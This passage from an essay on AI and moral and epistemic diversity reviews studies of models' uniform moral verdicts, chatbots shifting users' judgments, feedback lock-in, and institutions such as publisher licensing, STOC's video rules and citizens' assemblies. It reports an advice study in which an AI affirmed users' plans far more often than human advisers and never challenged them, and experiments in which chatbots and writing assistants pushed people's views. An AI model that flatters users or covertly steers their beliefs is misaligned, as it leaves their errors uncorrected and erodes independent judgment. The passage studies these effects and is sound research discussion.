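Anderson (2015) argues that traditional philosophical arguments, including the Golden Rule, did little to overcome the biases that racism and inequality had entrenched in America. Lay's protest fits her argument, since his listeners carried him out of the building when he asked how people who professed the Golden Rule could keep slaves. *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (Prindle Institute for Ethics, 2018) summarises her view that answering the question of slavery took many years, many kinds of people, and action as well as talk.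 In *Making Space for Justice*, Moody-Adams similarly treats social movements as a source of moral inquiry that philosophers should learn from.

In Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, Kitcher says that changes such as the abolition of slavery, wider opportunities for women and the acceptance of same-sex love came more slowly and unsteadily than they had to, though the last of these was unusually quick. His remedy is to model moral inquiry on an ideal conversation that includes the perspective of everyone affected.

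If Anderson and Kitcher are right, moral corrections still begin outside the prevailing view, but they depend less on solitary reflection than on harmed people complaining and others taking up their complaints. AI could interfere with either step. A worker who suspects that her treatment is unfair might ask an assistant, hear the usual justification and drop the complaint, which is how false consciousness could spread. Her employer might ask the assistant how workers feel instead of listening to them.

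The number of independent thinkers may matter less than whether others hear them. Suppose that anyone who thinks about a practice alone has a 0.3% chance of arriving at some unusual criticism of it. Among 1,000 such people, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. If nine in ten ask an AI instead, that chance falls to 26%. This is serious if only a small group, such as the nurses in one kind of ward, can see the problem. But in a country of 100 million people, about 30,000 would still reach the criticism even if the same share relied on AI.

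### How varied the moral answers of AI systems are

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (*The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, 2025) took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, reworded them so that models would not recognise them, and collected 51,776 human verdicts with reasons. They put each dilemma to ten models as many times as people had judged it. When people nearly all agreed, the models' verdicts matched theirs. On the most divisive dilemmas, the share of answers calling the behaviour acceptable differed by about 34 percentage points between GPT models and people, because the models often gave the same verdict almost every time.

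The models' reasons also varied less than people's. Autonomy made up 22% of the values the models mentioned, compared with 5.5% for people. The ten most common values were almost the same for both, but people also mentioned many others.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 with human annotators on 500 short moral questions. Each model agreed with the human majority about 88% of the time. For some questions, annotators also chose the principles behind their judgment from a list of ten that included harm, honesty and justice. The overlap between two annotators is the number of principles they share divided by the number that either chose.

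| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of value mentions taken by the ten most common values (Russo and colleagues) | 35% | 82% |
| Overlap in principles, everyday wrongs (Machidon and colleagues) | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Overlap in principles, excuses for not doing a duty (Machidon and colleagues) | 0.27 | 0.48 |

Machidon and colleagues used only five annotators, who can't represent the variety of human moral opinion, so the true gap may be larger. Both comparisons fit *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that describes models' moral preferences as almost deterministic and people's as graded.

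However, the models do not simply reflect majority opinion. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on 116 short scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Most models put more weight than the Americans did on care and fairness, and less on authority, loyalty and sanctity. In a community that values obedience highly, an assistant may therefore dissent. But it dissents in much the same way everywhere, so it can widen the range of views within one community while narrowing the range across communities.

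### Whether AI advice changes moral judgments

Uniform answers matter only if people adopt them. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. Each group moved towards its chatbot's theory, and the groups ended up almost a standard deviation apart in both their attachment to rules and their attachment to good outcomes. Two weeks later, when they judged the dilemmas alone again, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73 standard deviations, respectively. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments, but the dilemmas were the same each time, so some people may just have remembered their earlier decisions.

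A second experiment with 274 Americans added 11 proposed policies, including legal euthanasia, compulsory organ donation and more government surveillance, which the chatbots never discussed. Participants who were more attached to rules after talking to the rule-based chatbot were less willing to vote for any of the 11. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who worry about breaking a moral rule prefer not to endorse change. If so, an AI could slow moral change without defending any existing practice, though it would obstruct bad proposals as well as good ones.

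In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for a lower rating if a person's first rating was above five and for a higher one if it was below. The low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and the high ones fell from about 7.5 to 7.0. Both shifts were still there two weeks later. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, even without a chatbot. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation, but a chatbot that sometimes argued for more extreme ratings would have been a better test.

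People can also absorb an opinion without discussing it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, in which participants wrote about social questions such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. They wrote with an assistant whose suggested wording favoured one side, and their own attitudes shifted as a result. Mor Naaman of Cornell University calls this "the subtlest of manipulations" in the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

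In all these experiments, researchers had instructed the AI to favour a position. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied advice from ChatGPT-5.5 without such instructions. Participants talked to the AI, another person or nobody, then decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Participants found the AI more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, and chance could explain the differences.

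The AI seems to have adapted to the people it advised. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the prize, it gave everything to charity in all 20 trials, but the amounts it suggested in conversation averaged £36.70, about the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It affirmed people's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. It never openly challenged them, and human advisers did so in only 3% of conversations.

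An assistant that behaves this way does little to make people's moral views alike. It would have affirmed Lay as readily as the slave owners. But the slave owners needed somebody to contradict them, and if they had taken their questions to such an assistant instead of to each other, they would have heard even fewer objections. The evidence therefore supports two worries, that an AI that argues for one outlook can spread it and that an AI that agrees with everybody can leave each person's errors uncorrected. It is unclear which is more common in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, lists confident moral verdicts as a warning sign when the AI could have helped users clarify their own values.

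### How AI could help dissenters

An assistant can state the best case for an unpopular view to someone who knows nobody who holds it, and can raise objections without the social risk of arguing with a neighbour. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people may listen more openly because they do not suspect an AI of hidden motives. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) found that people will follow an AI away from the usual view. Its 165 participants answered moral dilemmas either alone, after four actors had given the same unusual answer, or after a supposed AI had given it. The AI had nearly as much influence as the actors when it added a sentence or two of reasoning, and clearly less when it didn't.

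Models can also produce more varied moral reasoning than they usually do. When Russo and colleagues prompted models with values that people often raise on each topic, the models' verdicts came 64% closer to the human ones, and the variety of values rose by 13%. But someone has to ask for this, and people who already suspect that the usual view is wrong are the most likely to ask. Those who have never doubted it will probably take the first answer.

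AI would also make dissent easier to express. According to Healey, the manuscript Lay brought to Franklin was a jumble of pages. An AI assistant could have turned it into a clear pamphlet within an hour. But Lay would still have been expelled, because his readers objected to what he said as well as how he said it.

AI can already supply moral arguments, and future systems may find moral inconsistencies that no person has noticed, so the claim that nothing else supplies moral corrections is too strong. If Anderson is right about slavery, though, people did not lack arguments against it. They had heard the Golden Rule all their lives, but those who profited from slavery did not apply it to slaves. Chatbots have changed minds about hypothetical dilemmas in which participants had nothing to lose, but it is less certain that they could do so when people would have to give something up.

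### Where the analogy with Rogers' model breaks down

In Rogers' model, a copied answer was usually right once and then became outdated. But a moral belief can be wrong from the start, as the belief that slavery was acceptable was, and faithful copying preserves such errors however slowly the world changes.

The model also assumes that whoever acts wrongly bears the loss, which is why some learners always remain, but moral errors often harm other people instead. Let v be the share of a right answer's benefit that goes to the person who holds it. A learner gets v − c and a copier gets v × a, so the two do equally well when a = 1 − c/v. With c = 0.3 and v = 1, this gives 70% accuracy and 12% learners, as before. If half the benefit goes to others (v = 0.5), accuracy falls to 40% and the share of learners to 3.5%. If v is 0.3 or less, nobody has a private reason to learn.

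A slave owner's v was negative, because the right answer would have deprived him of unpaid labour. Lay's c included expulsion from his religious community. Moral inquiry therefore depends much more than other inquiry on people who pursue it for reasons other than their own advantage.

### What could replace a check against the world

Critical social learning requires people to recognise when a belief they have copied is wrong. No quick test can show this for moral beliefs, but there are three partial substitutes for such a test.

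People can easily check whether a belief is consistent with others they hold, and an AI can help by pointing out, for example, that someone condemns in one case what she excuses in another. But a consistent set of beliefs can still be entirely wrong, and finding a contradiction doesn't show which belief to give up. A slave owner could resolve Lay's contradiction by freeing his slaves or by deciding that the Golden Rule did not cover them.

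Trying out a moral view in daily life provides information that reasoning can't. After his expulsion, Lay lived in a cave he had fitted out as a cottage, grew his own food, made his own clothes and refused anything that slaves had produced. He showed that a person could live without slave labour. This weakens the excuse that slave labour is indispensable, but it doesn't prove that slavery is wrong. Such experiments take years, and other people may dismiss the results as an eccentric's habits. An AI can report how earlier experiments turned out, but people have to carry out new ones.

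On moral questions, the testimony of those affected comes closest to an observation. A person who has been whipped knows something about whipping that its defenders do not. Testimony can mislead when people have accepted the judgments that justify their treatment, and some of those affected, such as animals and future generations, can't testify. An AI could make testimony much easier to find, translate and compare. But if it generates what those affected would probably say, it repeats earlier testimony and leaves out any harm that nobody has yet described.

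All three take more effort than running a program, and none produces a result that everyone has to accept. So for many moral questions, checking an answer properly is nearly as much work as thinking the question through, and there is little reason to copy first and check afterwards.

### When models learn values from people who consult them

Developers adjust models partly according to human judgments of which answers are better. Those judgments can correct a model only to the extent that people form them independently of it. Suppose 60% of people would reject a model's answer to some moral question if they thought about it alone. If a quarter of the raters instead accept the answer because an assistant gave it to them, only 45% of raters reject it, so a majority accepts it. Asking ten times as many raters would only give a more precise estimate of the 45%.

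A common influence also makes a large sample less informative. If the errors of 1,000 raters have a correlation of 0.1 because the raters consulted the same assistant, their average is about as reliable as that of ten independent people. Meanwhile, the model would appear to match human values better as people came to agree with it.

A rater who hears a good argument from an AI, considers the objections and changes her mind may judge better than before. But her agreement is no longer independent evidence that the AI is right. A developer who sees only her rating also can't tell whether she weighed the argument or just accepted it.

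### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop will eventually lead people to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change. In their mathematical model, each person repeatedly measures a fixed quantity with random error. An AI combines everyone's beliefs about the quantity and reports the result, which people then combine with their own measurements. The people and the AI both treat what they receive as independent evidence, although each person's belief already contains the AI's earlier reports, and those reports contain the person's earlier beliefs.

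Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. Qiu and colleagues prove that people's beliefs fail to reach the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

and that they do reach it if the product is smaller. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1, so a piece of evidence that travels from the AI to everyone and back returns at its full original weight. If both weights are 0.12, it returns 1.44 times as strong. After ten such trips it has about 38 times its original weight, and new measurements can't compete with it.

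This makes lock-in look almost unavoidable for an AI with millions of users only if the AI adds up its users' confidence. If it averages their confidence instead, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the product is λ₂, so lock-in requires people to give the AI's stated confidence more than full weight. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. They also mention forces that work against lock-in, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human data.

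The model assumes that people keep taking new measurements of the truth, which is too optimistic for moral questions. In the model, these measurements eventually correct every error as long as trust in the AI stays below the threshold. Moral beliefs have no comparable supply of measurements, so a shared error could persist even if people trusted the AI very little.

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 agents held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, an authority summarised the agents' opinions, and the agents read the summary and revised their views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. However, the same small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, generated both the agents and the authority, and the agents received no new evidence. People may behave very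 differently from copies of one model that defer to each other.

The evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT models over roughly a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages, selected those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after new versions, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

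Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. There are only three dates, and a new version may attract different tasks for reasons unrelated to what it learned from users. More importantly, the measure captures what people write about, not what they believe. Users could discuss a narrower range of moral subjects while disagreeing as much as before, or a wider range while agreeing more about each. A better test would randomly assign people to assistants that do or do not learn from their users, and record their moral judgments before they begin and again months later. Qiu and colleagues point out that the companies running the assistants are best placed to do this.

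## Institutions that sustain original human work and judgment

In the running example, 12% of people explore at equilibrium, but the average payoff would be highest at about 38%. At that share, copiers earn about 0.18 more than explorers, so a reward of that size would stop explorers from switching to copying. If everyone paid an equal share of the reward's total cost, each would pay 0.38 × 0.18, or about 0.07. Explorers and copiers would then both end up with 0.81, compared with 0.70 without the scheme. The reward equals the learning externality, because at 38% one more explorer adds about 0.18 right answers among the copiers.

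Individuals won't make this contribution unprompted. Suppose one person in a population of 1,000 contributes her 0.07 alone. Dividing it among the roughly 120 explorers raises each one's reward by less than 0.001 and makes copying more accurate by the same amount. The population gains about eight times what she gave, but she gets back less than a hundredth of her contribution.

A compulsory levy works only if payment depends on exploring. If the owners of old answers kept nine tenths of the money, the share of explorers would rise only from 12% to 15%. Everybody else would end up with 0.68, less than they had before the levy. For them to break even, about 17% of the money has to go to people who explore.

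Rewards are also not the best remedy for every question. If checking a copied answer costs 0.05, the average payoff reaches 0.93 without any levy. Institutions can therefore be sorted by what they change in the models:

| What changes | Effect in the models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for exploring | More people explore | Licence fees, pay for experts, academic credit |
| Cost of checking | More people reject bad answers | Explanatory videos, interviews, labels |
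| Pooling of findings | Each discovery reaches more people | Wikipedia, public forums |
| Variety of attempts | The best attempts improve | Independent laboratories, citizens' assemblies |

(Capping the accuracy of AI advice also makes exploring more attractive by comparison, but it does so by making copying worse.)

### Payment for human writing

AI companies now pay many publishers. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that Meta signed seven multi-year deals in December 2025, and that a later three-year deal with News Corp is worth up to $50 million a year. OpenAI's deals with two Indian newspaper groups could bring them about $5 million and $3 million a year, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026). Anthropic had long relied on the legal doctrine of fair use instead of paying. It signed its first paid deal with a news publisher,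 the Associated Press, in November 2026 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*).

At $100,000 per reporter, News Corp's $50 million would pay for 500 reporters. Meta's partners have disclosed little about the terms, so it is unclear whether the money pays for any. An executive at the magazine publisher People Inc. called its agreement with Meta an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal". A flat fee does not change with the number of reporters in the newsroom, at least until the contract comes up for renewal.

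Some newer contracts tie payment to use. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) describes a shared licence that pays publishers according to how much of their content an AI product uses and whether it credits them. This comes closer to rewarding exploration, because people ask a lot about recent events and an archive can't answer those questions. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) also finds that training is becoming less common in such deals, which should shift money from old text to new. But payment by use favours popular subjects. An investigation of one town's water supply may matter a great deal to the town but generate few queries. Under the Yahoo licence, an article that an AI product uses only to check a fact may also earn less, though checking facts is among the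 most valuable uses of new reporting.

On discussion sites, users do the exploring but the company gets paid. Reddit's licence with Google brings in roughly $60 million a year (Insider Monkey, *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google's (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal*). Reddit's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $895 million (EconoTimes, *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further*, 2026), of which $847 million came from advertising (Rijo, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m*, 2026). That leaves about $48 million from everything else, including data licences. If Reddit divided all of it among its 130 million daily users, each would get 37 cents for the quarter, which is unlikely to motivate anyone to write up a repair for others.

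Reddit may give up its licensing deal with Google because Google's AI answers use Reddit discussions without sending readers to the site. It also plans to test a version that only logged-in users can read, partly to keep AI companies from copying its posts (Vargas, 2026, *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*). This would protect Reddit's bargaining position and advertising, but it would make posts harder to find for people without an account. Seeking a higher price for data could therefore reduce the pooling of knowledge.

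Website owners can also charge for automated copying of their pages. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, introduced a system that lets a site answer an AI company's crawler (a program that copies pages in bulk) with a price instead of the page. A crawler can avoid the charge by posing as an ordinary visitor, but courts offer some protection. Tobitt reports that a judge found it plausible that the AI company Perplexity had conspired to get around access controls and obtain Reddit's material through other firms' scrapers, and allowed the case to proceed. However, lawsuits are slow, and small sites can't afford them.

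AI companies pay individuals most directly when they commission new material. Mercor, a firm that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write and grade training examples, said it was paying contractors more than $1.5 million a day in October 2025. Over a year, that would be about eleven times the maximum value of News Corp's deal with Meta. However, the company that commissions the work decides which questions are worth asking and keeps the results, so rivals and universities learn nothing from them.

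The main objection to all these payments is that they raise the price of building AI, which hurts new developers and academic researchers most. Collective licences with standard terms could reduce the problem by sparing both sides hundreds of separate negotiations. SPUR, a coalition of publishers, is trying to agree on common standards, and Tobitt (2026), in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*, reports that its membership is growing quickly. But standard terms would solve the problem of archive owners only if they set a higher price for recent first-hand reports than for old material.

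### Wikipedia and other shared knowledge

Wikipedia is valuable because it pools what others have found, and its editors work for free. The Wikimedia Foundation relies mainly on donations, but people who read Wikipedia's content in a chatbot never see its appeals for money. Bots are also expensive to serve. In April 2025 the Foundation reported that they accounted for about 65% of its most expensive traffic but only 35% of page views, because they fetch obscure pages that its nearby servers don't have stored.

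The Foundation has responded by selling large companies a fast, well-organised feed of the articles, which anyone may still copy free of charge. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are among the customers. Unlike a login requirement, this raises money without restricting readers' access. The scheme's weakness is that companies can refuse to pay and keep crawling, although the Foundation can slow down crawlers that overload its servers.

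Since August 2025, administrators of the English Wikipedia have been able to delete a page without the usual week of discussion if it shows clear signs that nobody reviewed the AI output, such as references that don't exist or a leftover phrase addressed to the chatbot's user. This can spare volunteers hours of checking references in an article that took a minute to generate. People can evade the rule by removing the leftover phrases, so it mostly catches the careless. It still seems well aimed, because it penalises people for failing to check AI text while leaving alone editors who use AI and verify every sentence.

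### Tests of whether authors understand their work

A reward for exploring also attracts people who only pretend to explore. Suppose copiers can present AI answers as their own discoveries, and half of these claims succeed. Pretenders would then collect half the reward on average, so it would have to double to 0.36 to keep the same incentive to explore. Every copier would also have a reason to claim it. Rewards for original work therefore depend on easy ways to tell who did it.

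Universities face this problem because they award jobs based on published papers. A statistician writing for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics recalls that in May 2026 GPT-5.5 could help produce a sophisticated new paper within days, and that by July GPT-5.6 had cut this to hours or even minutes. The statistician could no longer picture an academic future for the young researchers they were mentoring.

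In response to AI, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is testing new rules for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the reason is that people can now use AI to make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field, and that such authors couldn't answer basic questions after a talk. Each author may submit at most five papers. The organisers publish all submissions under the authors' names, and an author must explain each paper in a video. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it.

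STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20 to 30 minute video with an author visible on screen. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

Using recorded talks to check that authors understand their papers seems to take little work. If one person watched 25 minutes of video for each of the 1,665 papers submitted, the 99 members of the programme committee would spend about seven hours each. An author can record the talk in an afternoon unless she first has to learn her own proof.

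The limit of five papers has not kept submissions down. STOC received about 800 in each of the previous two years, and the organisers thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The list STOC made public in early November had 1,665. Submissions to two related conferences with earlier deadlines had risen by 50% and 66%, so newer AI models may explain part of STOC's larger increase. Some papers may have dropped out since the list was posted, because it predates the video deadline of 16 November. It will not be clear whether the videos keep out authors who don't understand their work before the committee announces its decisions in February 2027.

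Submission limits can exclude the wrong people. In his blog post *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow warns that the cap may hurt students whose adviser has already used all five submissions, and that the videos may disadvantage people who aren't native speakers of English. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, is stricter with newcomers. For 2027 it allows 20 papers per author but only one for anyone who has never published at a major conference in the field, which disadvantages newcomers with more than one good idea. STOC's organisers can reply that they grant exceptions on request, ignore the videos' production quality and mainly review the paper. But their instructions also let reviewers reject a paper for its talk without considering its technical merits, which weakens that reply.

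Authors may also cheat. Fortnow thinks that faking a whole video with AI is too expensive for now and that an AI-written script would be easy to notice. Neither protection is likely to last. Live questions are harder to prepare for, which is one reason to test understanding again when people apply for jobs.

### Hiring and examinations

*How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) reprints a proposal from a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones. Committees would also test the candidate's understanding of those works more thoroughly than before, for example in a blackboard talk. Under the three-work limit, a candidate who produced twelve papers with AI would have no advantage in numbers over one who produced three. *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026* (siddevic) similarly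 argues that the number of ordinary papers may no longer be a useful sign of quality, and that only good papers count.

The proposal rewards understanding more than exploration, because a candidate could bring three results that an AI found if she had studied them closely. Understanding is still useful, since people who understand a field can notice when an AI's answer is wrong and can teach others. But the proposal does less to raise the share of people who make discoveries themselves than its supporters might hope.

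It also takes time that committees may not spend. When Fortnow chaired a department, he asked each applicant to upload a single paper, and he isn't sure that anyone always read it. He has little faith in the alternatives, because candidates will word their AI disclosures carefully once jobs depend on them, and many recommendation letters now seem to come from AI. He suggests that an AI interviewer could test how well candidates know their own work, but expects departments to be uneasy about it.

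Employers outside universities face the same choice. *Interviewing in the age of AI* (2026) argues for generally keeping AI out of job interviews and notes that Anthropic tells applicants to complete take-home tests "without Claude unless we indicate otherwise". Nobody can enforce that rule at home, so a test of unaided ability needs supervision. Schools have another reason to hold such tests, because in the Turkish experiment only the unaided exam showed that students who practised with the ordinary GPT-4 chat had learned less.

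Critics can fairly object that unaided tests measure work nobody will do unaided. A reasonable compromise would be to let students use AI in part of an examination and reserve the supervised part for the knowledge they need to recognise a bad answer. A nurse, for instance, should be able to tell without help that a dose is ten times too high, even if she never calculates one by hand again.

### Credit for human authors

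Academic credit rewards exploration, and mathematicians have tried to reserve that credit for people. A working group published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* in June 2026 with the support of the International Mathematical Union. The declaration holds that credit and responsibility should remain with humans. It asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use and to actively search for the human work behind an AI result. It also opposes the use of their writing as training data without consent. Its *Signatories* page lists 4,443 names.

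The mathematician Geordie Williamson supports the declaration but calls it "already (!) unrealistic" to allow only human authors. The declaration ties responsibility for errors to credit for ideas, though the two could be separated. Somebody has to answer for errors, and only a person or an organisation can. Credit for an idea is a matter of fact, and a rule that gives it to a person who merely typed the question would reward the wrong activity.

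profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, raises a different problem. Mathematicians normally cite the results they use directly, and leave out the results on which those depend. As AI proofs pile up on top of human ones, the human work moves further down the chain and drops out of the references, even if everyone behaves well. Software could trace the whole chain for proofs in a formal language, but it would find only logical dependence. It would miss the person whose question or failed attempt pointed the way.

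Credit could also go to people who explain results. The declaration suggests that mathematical organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments in AI proofs. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, expects people to eventually read, repair and rewrite OpenAI's hard-to-read October papers, but adds after each such prediction that it "will take time". AI can shorten that time. Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of one of the proofs and got one. STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors AI feedback on errors before they submitted to the 2026 conference. Such tools make checking easier for everybody, including people who did no exploring themselves.

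The declaration also calls for public laboratories and computing facilities independent of industry. It raises the concern that mathematicians will choose questions because AI can handle them. A laboratory with its own budget could pursue questions that no company finds useful, which would preserve variety in research. In the simulations of competing groups, though, distinct habits survived only when people learned mostly within their own group, but researchers everywhere use the same few AI systems. Public funding is also limited, so independent laboratories will probably have access to weaker models than companies do.

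### Labels for human and AI text

Labels could help developers find fresh data. In the running example, when AI models write half of the training text, about 25% of people have to find things out for themselves to keep a model's answers right 70% of the time. If developers could filter out four fifths of the model-written text, about 15% would be enough. Even if the filter also removed a random half of the human-written text, the figure would be only 17%, though less text would remain on rare subjects.

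One common label is a watermark, which the developer builds into the model's choice of words. Before each word, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the model slightly favours one of them. In ordinary text, about half of the words come from the favoured halves. If 70% of a model's words do, a 200-word answer contains about 140 such words instead of 100, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million. A 20-word answer contains 14 instead of 10, which happens by chance about 6% of the time, so short texts are hard to identify. Rewording gradually removes the watermark, and people who run an open model on their own computers can switch it off. Detection software doesn't need the developer's cooperation, but it often misses text from newer models, as Ibrahim and Zaki found on Reddit.

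The third method is to ask authors. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains that FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text in 2026 but will allow it with disclosure in 2027. In *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, Gasarch (2026) argues that authors have no reason to lie if disclosure doesn't affect whether a paper is accepted, but then he doesn't see why anybody collects the information. One answer is that people outside the conference could use it. Developers could select training text with it, and researchers could measure how much of a field's work still comes from people. Both uses require honest answers, so it may be best not to use the answers for anything else, including deciding which papers to accept.

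All these labels record who chose the words, which is a poor guide to who found something out. People may have AI write up their own discoveries, or they may retype a chatbot's answer. The labels also penalise people who rely on AI to write in a second language. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable form, but exempts tools that only help with standard editing. This exemption is sensible, but it still concerns the wording rather than who made the discovery.

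For fresh data, a more useful label would describe the observation. The programmer could state which version of the library she ran, when she ran it, and which payment went missing. People can invent such details, or have an AI invent them, but anyone with the same version can repeat the test. If nobody can repeat an observation, such as what a patient said about her pain, readers would still have to trust the person who reported it.

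### Citizens' assemblies

Some institutions collect judgments instead of discoveries. In a citizens' assembly, residents chosen by lot hear evidence, discuss a public question and vote on recommendations. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in a wide range of cases, and a year later two thirds of voters chose to lift the constitutional ban. Members hear directly from experts and from people affected by the decision, so their votes can reflect information that wasn't in any earlier text. Those votes are worth much less if most members take their view from the same AI system.

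Organisers can control what members hear in the room, but not what they ask a chatbot in the evening. A ban on chatbots would be almost impossible to enforce, and it would take away help from members who struggle with technical documents or the language of the meeting. These are often the people that selection by lot was meant to include.

The order of events is easier to control. Members could vote privately after hearing the evidence and before using any AI, then vote again at the end. The first vote would record what they thought on their own, so a large shift towards the AI's usual answer would at least be visible. Some members will have asked an AI about the subject before they arrive, so even the first vote would not be fully independent.

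Organisers could also offer an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of the members and compare the two halves' votes. With 50 people in each half, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 15 percentage points, so a single assembly would reveal only a very strong influence. By pooling results from ten assemblies, organisers could detect a gap of about 6 points. But members are meant to talk to each other, so each half would pick up some of the other's views. The two halves would have to vote before they met, or the comparison would understate the AI's influence.
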